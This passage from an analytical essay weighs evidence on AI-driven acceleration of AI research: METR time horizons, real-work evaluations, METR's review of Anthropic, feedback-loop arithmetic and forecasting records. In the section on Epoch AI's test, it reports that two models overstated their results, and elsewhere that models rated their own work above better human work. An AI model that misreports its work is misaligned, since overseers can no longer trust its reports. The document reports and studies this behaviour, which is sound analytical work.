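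The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times, including those from people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same.

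Ability can grow unevenly even when time horizons double at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, as METR assumes, but difficulty barely increased between about two and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement in ability, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much bigger one. The two gains look identical on METR's graph because both are tenfold increases.

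This matters for forecasts that extend the graph to tasks of months or years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will continue the old pattern. The horizon could jump from one month to one year after a modest improvement if tasks in that range turn out to be about equally hard for AI, or it could stall if month-long tasks need an ability that current models lack.

### The November 2026 update

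By early 2026, few test tasks were still too hard for the best models. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the exact number literally but still concluded that AI was improving faster than she had predicted in January. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

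Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. If four experts each spend a 40-hour week on one task, timing it takes 160 hours. Timing 30 such tasks takes 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work for one person. METR was already skipping much of this work in January, when it had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly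 every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. But most of the human completion times in the new task collection are estimates.

METR also added tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, but the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, the models did worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who has long criticised benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and told MIT Technology Review that the poor results did not surprise him.

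AI may still be improving at judgment despite these results. In the test-design task, METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But there are only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment, even though judgment may determine when AI can do research on its own.

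### Tests on real work

Another approach is to give AI a piece of real work and have people who know the job examine the result. Kapoor, Narayanan and others started a project called CRUX to do this regularly. In these tests, which they call *open-world evaluations*, researchers give the AI a few long, messy tasks and study in detail what it did instead of calculating an average score.

In CRUX's first experiment, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Publishing an app requires forms, a store listing and Apple's approval as well as code, so the agent had to use systems that weren't designed for a test. It succeeded with only one human intervention, which was avoidable. The experiment shows that AI can sometimes do real work with little help, and it was run by researchers whose view of AI would lead them to expect trouble. But one attempt at a simple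 app can't show how often an agent would succeed.

Research was harder for the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a success rate, but the failures fit METR's findings, because the agents could do the technical work but did not produce research that experts would accept.

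In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so readers could not have predicted the 17-point difference from the index.

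The weaknesses were again mostly in judgment. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason to distrust scores that one AI gives another. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and 82% of a professional standard is a good result for systems that the same company also sells for writing emails. An observer should not read too much into "none met the standard", because a model that fell just short on every task would get the same verdict as one that fell far short.

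The tests described so far have AI work alone, but METR has also measured how much AI helps programmers who use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

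Many of the developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it could complete half of the hour-long tasks in METR's collection. Yet it slowed down these experts when they worked on their own code. They had to write instructions, wait, and check or repair its output, and they knew the project so well that AI had less to add. The result is also a reason to be cautious about surveys in which users say that AI has made them faster, including Anthropic's.

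METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that the slowdown has ended. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with. METR decided to redesign the experiment because of these problems.

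So the 2025 trial no longer fairly describes how AI affects programming, and the follow-up is a poor measure of how much AI helps now. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes this kind of trial harder to run when its results would be most valuable.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that extrapolations from METR's data greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, so the extrapolated ones would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

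METR did not measure those longer horizons. Naam's comparison uses estimates of METR horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In an addendum, Naam answers the objection that this index might not be the ideal measure. The converted figures look plausible. If the working week in METR's November update is a 50% horizon and the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours.

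The size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared. Naam also reports gaps of 133 and 177 times, but these compare the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models on 1 September. The smaller gaps are fairer because they compare the internal figures with estimates for the same models.

But even for the same model, the two kinds of horizon may measure different things. METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies may count how long their own experienced staff would take. If an employee who knows the code is six times as fast as a newcomer, a task that METR would list as 96 minutes would count as 16 minutes at the company. The two horizons would then differ sixfold even if the AI did equally well in both places.

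Naam also objects that some requests at work may be impossible for any model, perhaps because the model lacks access to a file or because the request makes no sense. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). On GPT-5's curve, that reduces the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, a factor of about 5.5. If 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have to succeed at all the others, and if more were, it would have no 80% horizon.

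A factor of 6 for familiarity and 5.5 for impossible requests would together account for the whole 33-fold gap. These factors are invented, and smaller ones would leave part of the gap unexplained. But they show that some of the gap could come from how people time the work and which requests they count, so a ratio of 33 does not mean that METR has exaggerated AI's ability by a factor of 33.

Naam's argument about growth is stronger. According to Faisal, the gap between the two horizons has roughly tripled since June. If newcomers are always six times slower than staff and 15% of requests are always impossible, both horizons should still grow at the same rate. A widening gap suggests that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. It could also mean that employees are giving better models harder and vaguer requests, which would hold the internal horizon down. The internal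 trend covers only June to October at OpenAI, so it is too early to choose between these explanations.

Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less, and he criticises Anthropic for having METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Epoch AI's test gives some support to the suggestion that Anthropic is ahead, because the Claude model did much better at real work than an OpenAI model with similar benchmark scores. An internal horizon from OpenAI may therefore understate what the best available model can do.

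Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's graph as a forecast of how much office work AI can take over. We won't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real work is, or whether it is growing, until someone times and grades the same tasks in the same way in both settings.

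### How to read a new score

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model has a time horizon of one month. If the tasks were self-contained software projects with complete instructions, the result is good evidence about that kind of project and weaker evidence about running a research team. It also matters whether anyone timed people doing the month-long tasks or only estimated how long they would take.

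The observer should then find out who graded the work. A program can confirm that code passes its tests or that a proof is correct, and for a proof that may be enough. But a program can't assess whether a research question was worth asking. The best graders for that are people who would have to use the result, as when METR's staff judged the tests that AI had designed for them. A grade from another AI deserves less trust, given how the models in Epoch AI's study rated their own work.

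Whether AI saves money on a task depends on both its reliability and the cost of using it and checking its work. Suppose a person would do a task for $100. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs $50, and the person has to do the task anyway if the AI fails. At a 50% success rate, using AI costs an average of $120 per task (70 + 0.5 × 100), so it loses money. At 80%, it costs $90. If a program can check the work for almost nothing, using AI costs only about $70 per task even at 50%. A model with a modest success rate can therefore be very valuable in mathematics and coding, where programs can often check the work, but useless for work that a person has to check slowly.

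Reliability matters much less for rare discoveries. If a model proves a famous conjecture once in a hundred attempts, the conjecture is still proved, and the 99 failures cost only money if a program can reject them. Reliability matters far more for an agent that runs a company's experiments for a month without supervision, because one bad decision in the first week could waste the other three. AI research contains both kinds of work. A higher score on automatically graded tasks mostly shows progress on the first kind, so before believing that AI can run research by itself, an observer should want to see experts accept its judgment on problems where no program can check the answer.

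## Weigh evidence from inside AI companies

A handful of companies build the most capable models, and if AI takes over AI research, it will do so there first. Evidence from inside these companies therefore bears more directly than their products do on the first of Williams's three claims, that recursive self-improvement is imminent. The products also depend on what a company chooses to sell and how much computing power it gives each customer.

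Outsiders see little of the evidence from inside AI companies. Companies use new models themselves before selling them, and never release some of them. They can also run a model with far more computing power than any customer would use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the difference at something like 10,000 times. Companies keep much of the other evidence secret because an exact account of how AI speeds up their research would help their competitors.

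The figures that companies do publish can be hard to interpret. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A system that can do some tasks lasting days but fails at about half of those lasting a few hours is useful, but needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI also expects overall progress to speed up by less than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

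### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic invited METR to do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

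This was much better access than METR had been getting. For its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic could edit the text. In the new assessment, METR controlled its own conclusions, but its staff still worked from records and conversations. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

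The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
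| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range when METR varied its method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The third row deserves more attention than the second. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, while the wider range also reflects choices about how to do the analysis. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well.

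Comparing Anthropic's pace with its own past could also overstate the speedup, because Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. Suppose the normal pace is 10 points a year, and Anthropic gained 8 a year before October 2025 and 15 a year afterwards. Its pace would have nearly doubled, but would be only 1.5 times the normal one.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said AI could help without producing brilliant ideas, because people now try many more of the experiments they used to skip when setup took a day or two. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts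 of training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The redactions particularly weaken this conclusion, because readers can't check the analysis of bottlenecks and have to trust METR's judgement. Even the METR team did not agree unanimously on the overall estimate.

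### Why released models could suggest a slower change

Internal models make it much harder to believe that AI progress jumped once, with the Mythos model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, and then returned to its old pace. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could still reasonably argue that there was a single jump.

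A few unreleased models can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose scores used to rise by one point a month. In one account of what happened next, they keep rising at that pace but also jump by six points in the sixth month. In the other, they rise by two points a month from the start. After six months, scores are up 12 points in both accounts, so a model released then can't show which is right. After a year, they are up 18 points in the first and 24 in the second. If the newest model is still inside the company, only its employees can tell which account is right.

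Outsiders will eventually see what insiders have seen if the company releases the model or a better one. But if AI is speeding up research, the company's internal models may get further ahead in the meantime. If the pace of progress has doubled, outsiders who are six months behind are missing twice as much progress as before.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps.

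AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before. If computing power contributed only half a unit all along, algorithms must contribute 2.5 times as much to double the total. Cotra settles on two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

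Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, output grows with the square root of the work, so getting two to three times as much output takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much work because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which helps more than having ten times as many staff because people in large teams get in each other's way.

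In October, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The two figures match well, but neither is precise. The second step squares the result of the first, which magnifies small errors. If AI has made overall progress 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same assumptions imply that algorithms would need to contribute 1.8 times as much, and researchers would need to do only about three times as much work.

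The polls consisted of emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". When Anthropic reported that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to disclose the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR's 2025 programming trial showed that people can feel they are working faster when they are actually slower.

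### Narayanan's chain

In September 2026, Narayanan responded on Substack to a chart in which Anthropic tracked how far AI had automated its research. He described a series of steps that starts with delegating tasks and ends with an intelligence explosion, and argued that no step implies the next.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, companies would produce vastly more software and no longer need engineers. AI now writes roughly that much of the code on many teams, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in research. AI would take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people would do the essential but hard-to-specify work in between.

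He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual researchers have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has been slowing down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

The chain is useful for sorting the evidence available by December 2026:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People delegate research tasks to AI | Routine at OpenAI and Anthropic |
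| AI completes the tasks by itself | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours |
| AI runs the whole research process | Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering, but experts rejected their research |
| Progress gets faster | METR estimates about twice the old pace at Anthropic, on well-specified tasks |
| Each better AI speeds up work on the next | METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration |
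| An intelligence explosion | None |

Narayanan is right that no step guarantees the next, but the table also shows that a later step can begin before an earlier one is complete. Anthropic seems to be progressing faster even though AI does not run its research, so automating many separate tasks may be enough to double the pace.

That weakens the comparison with software engineering, where gains have been smaller, but it does not answer the production-progress paradox, because AECI measures performance on benchmarks. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that companies train models specifically on problems with checkable answers.

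### When the loop can sustain itself

AI can help to build better AI without causing an explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts all such help as recursive self-improvement, whether it explodes, speeds up progress by some fixed multiple or soon fizzles out. The outcome depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next round:

gain in the next round = k × gain in this round

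The number k is the product of two effects. Suppose a 1% better model speeds up research by 0.4%, and 1% more research makes the next model 0.5% better. Then k is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If k is below 1, each gain is smaller than the one before. If k is 1, the gains stay the same size, and if k is above 1, they grow. The table starts with a 10% improvement and assumes nothing else changes.

| k | Gains in the first three rounds | Level after ten rounds (start = 1) |
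|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 10%, 2%, 0.4% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 10%, 12%, 14.4% | 9.5 |

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2 in this formula. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies, because companies also keep adding chips, money and people.

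METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. If those other inputs contribute a steady gain in each round, the total pace settles at 1/(1 − k) times what it would be without the loop, so a k of 0.2 would make progress only 1.25 times as fast. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, with 80% of the increase due to AI. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which requires a k of about 0.4. METR's lower figure of 1.3 times gives a k of about 0.2, in line with Naam, and its higher figure of 3 times gives about 0.6.

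This calculation is crude and assumes that the pace has settled. But all three values are below 1, so the acceleration at Anthropic does not yet show that the loop can sustain itself. The clearest sign that k had passed 1 would be a pace that kept rising without faster growth in chips or staff. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment, published nearly six weeks later, is good evidence against this, at least for Anthropic.

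A stronger reply to Naam is that k could rise steeply as people do less of the work. Suppose AI does half of the research and people do the other half at their usual speed. If AI does its half 10 times as fast as people would, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does its half 100 times as fast, the whole job still goes only about 2 times as fast, because the people's half takes as long as before. If AI did all of the research, going from 10 to 100 times human speed would make the whole job 10 times faster. Today's k could therefore be a poor guide to k in a fully automated laboratory.

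Two things could still hold k down. The first is that good ideas may get harder to find, as the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from a model of AI research that Smith summarises. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of it takes more to achieve. The second is computing power, since even a brilliant automated researcher has to wait for experiments to run and models to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that this would slow the loop but that there are plausible ways around it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated researchers might keep shortening their own wait. We can't tell from the published data whether they could do so fast enough to offset the shortage of easy ideas.

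### Whether AI can supply the ideas

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of research. It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. The first two models tested fell far short of the human method, and both overstated their results in their reports. That would be a serious fault in an AI that had to decide what to try next.

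Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Anyone repeating such tests will face the same problem, because each good new idea enters the next model's training data soon after people publish it.

The test is more consistent with METR's assessment than it first appears. A company can improve its models through thousands of small adjustments, and AI that sets up experiments quickly will speed up this work even if people supply every important idea. But people would remain a bottleneck, and k would stay low. If AI began to match human researchers on tests like Epoch AI's, using methods it had never seen, that would be much stronger evidence that superintelligence is near than another rise in the amount of code it writes.

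In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who expects AI to start improving itself soon, answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel predicts. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. But the prediction is about AI research, where Patel expects AI to learn by checking its own answers. Epoch AI's result counts somewhat against this view, because the models could measure how well their methods worked and still found little. However, they had only thousands of dollars to spend, a tiny budget for an AI company, and companies already have better models.

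### What the companies' conduct suggests

People also look for clues in what AI companies do. OpenAI has put advertisements in ChatGPT and released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Companies that expected to own a superintelligence in a few years would seem to have little reason to bother with advertisements or a stock market listing.

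AI companies need money before they can build superintelligence. Chips and electricity cost billions of dollars long before any superintelligence could bring in revenue, and a company that runs out of money will lose to one that doesn't. As *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes, more revenue buys more computing power, which helps to build the next model. A leader who expects superintelligence in 2029 would therefore want advertising revenue in 2026, as would one who expects only a profitable software business.

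Suppose companies whose leaders expect superintelligence soon have an 85% chance of selling shares, and other AI companies have a 90% chance. A sale then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, which would lower a 12% estimate that superintelligence is near to a little over 11%. The estimate should change by even less than that, because the sale is evidence only about what the leaders believe, and they could be wrong.

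How a company spends money should reveal more about its leaders' beliefs than how it raises money. According to a social media post that Smith included in an introduction to Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that the company ranks AI that can do AI research far above models that sell. If OpenAI turned away paying customers to keep chips for research, that would be good evidence that its leaders believed what they said. Share sales can also be informative. Issuing new shares raises money for research, but founders who sell a large part of their own holdings give up much of what they would gain if their predictions came true.

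Public warnings are harder to interpret. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September, while METR was examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down the improvement of AI models. Amodei may sincerely fear rapid self-improvement, but his call could also serve a company that wants to look responsible or wants its rivals to slow down. Anthropic kept improving its models at about twice the old pace, which a company might do either because it doubts the danger or because it doesn't trust its competitors to stop.

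### How much to discount an interested source

A report is weaker evidence if its source would have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a company announces that AI is greatly speeding up its research, and that the chance of an honest announcement like this is 60% if superintelligence is near and 15% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, which would raise the probability that superintelligence is near from 12% to 35%.

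Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the company would make the announcement whether or not superintelligence is near, perhaps to impress investors. Out of 100 worlds in which superintelligence is near, the company makes the announcement in 30 regardless and in 60% of the other 70, for a total of 72. Out of 100 worlds in which superintelligence is not near, the company makes the announcement in 30 plus 15% of the other 70, or 40.5. The ratio falls to 72/40.5, or about 1.8.

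| Chance of the announcement whatever the truth | Likelihood ratio | A 12% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 35% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 20% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 16% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 13% |

The discount also limits how strongly an announcement can count as evidence. If there is a 30% chance that the company would make the announcement regardless, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however dramatic the announcement is. A company can raise this limit only by making its statements harder to fake, for example by publishing the underlying data or letting an outsider check them.

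In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) advises caution about Anthropic's figures because a company about to sell shares to the public benefits from appearing to accelerate. But Anthropic also had a reason to keep its estimate down, because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

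Anthropic's public statement was, if anything, too modest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic then told investors, in a regulatory filing before its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies that sell shares can be sued for hiding risks, so they tend to list even unlikely ones. This makes the filing's wording weaker evidence than the same wording in a research paper.

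Observers should discount METR's assessment less than Anthropic's announcements, because METR is funded by donations and has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data, and a company whose research had not sped up might never have invited METR in. Observers should allow for that selection even if every number in the assessment is correct.

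## Use forecasters' records, expert disagreement and market prices

Most people cannot judge METR's redacted evidence or rerun Epoch AI's tests, but they can find out which forecasters have been right about AI, why experts disagree, and whether investors behave as if superintelligence were near.

### How past forecasts fared

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. According to Williams, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so this miss alone would not prove much.

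But other people also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium problems, famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

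| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI won gold in July 2025 |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium problem around 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 74.5% |
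| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | About $65 billion |
| No large effect on jobs or GDP by late 2026 | Most forecasters | Correct |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Wrong |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, but Todd often guessed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as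 tiny, though it was as big a step as the later rise from 10% to 20%.

Software is a partial exception to Todd's headline. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* had overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated it, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. That is a good result, given that the scenario's writers expected events to move somewhat more slowly than it described. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published the individual predictions and outcomes, so others can check them.

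Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well, although Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda turned out to be less effective than feared.

Even people who measure AI for a living have trouble forecasting it a few months ahead. In January 2026, Cotra of METR predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and probably no more than 40. A few weeks later she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. METR's November finding of roughly a working week falls between her two forecasts, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

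Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long expected slower progress, said on a 2025 Epoch AI podcast that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He found this more informative than the models' progress in mathematics, because it showed that customers valued what AI could do. Todd may have overcorrected with his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

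Predictions of disruption have been much less accurate. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits the mistake. AI did become useful for reading scans, but it made radiologists more productive instead of replacing them.

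AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August it had resolved five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. Hinton's prediction failed, as did Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

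Five predictions chosen because they drew attention can't show how accurate AI leaders usually are, and some of the verdicts are debatable. AI now writes about 90% of the code on many teams, so Amodei was roughly a year early. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's prediction as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar line in their own scenario, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", to be fairly accurate. Vague predictions like these can be graded in different ways, but Musk's was much clearer and turned out to be wrong.

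### Whether a good record carries over

Nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so nobody's accuracy on them can be checked. An observer has to decide how much weight to give a good record of forecasting benchmark results when the event in question is of a different kind.

Suppose one forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of winning Olympiad gold, another gave it 2.3%, and AI then won. An observer who had trusted them equally should now trust the first about nine times as much on similar questions. Now suppose the first gives superintelligence a 50% chance within ten years and the second gives it 3%. Trusting them equally gives an estimate of about 27%, while trusting the first nine times as much gives 45%. If the observer thinks there is only a one in four chance that skill at forecasting AI's results on mathematics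 tests carries over to forecasting superintelligence, the estimate should be about 31%.

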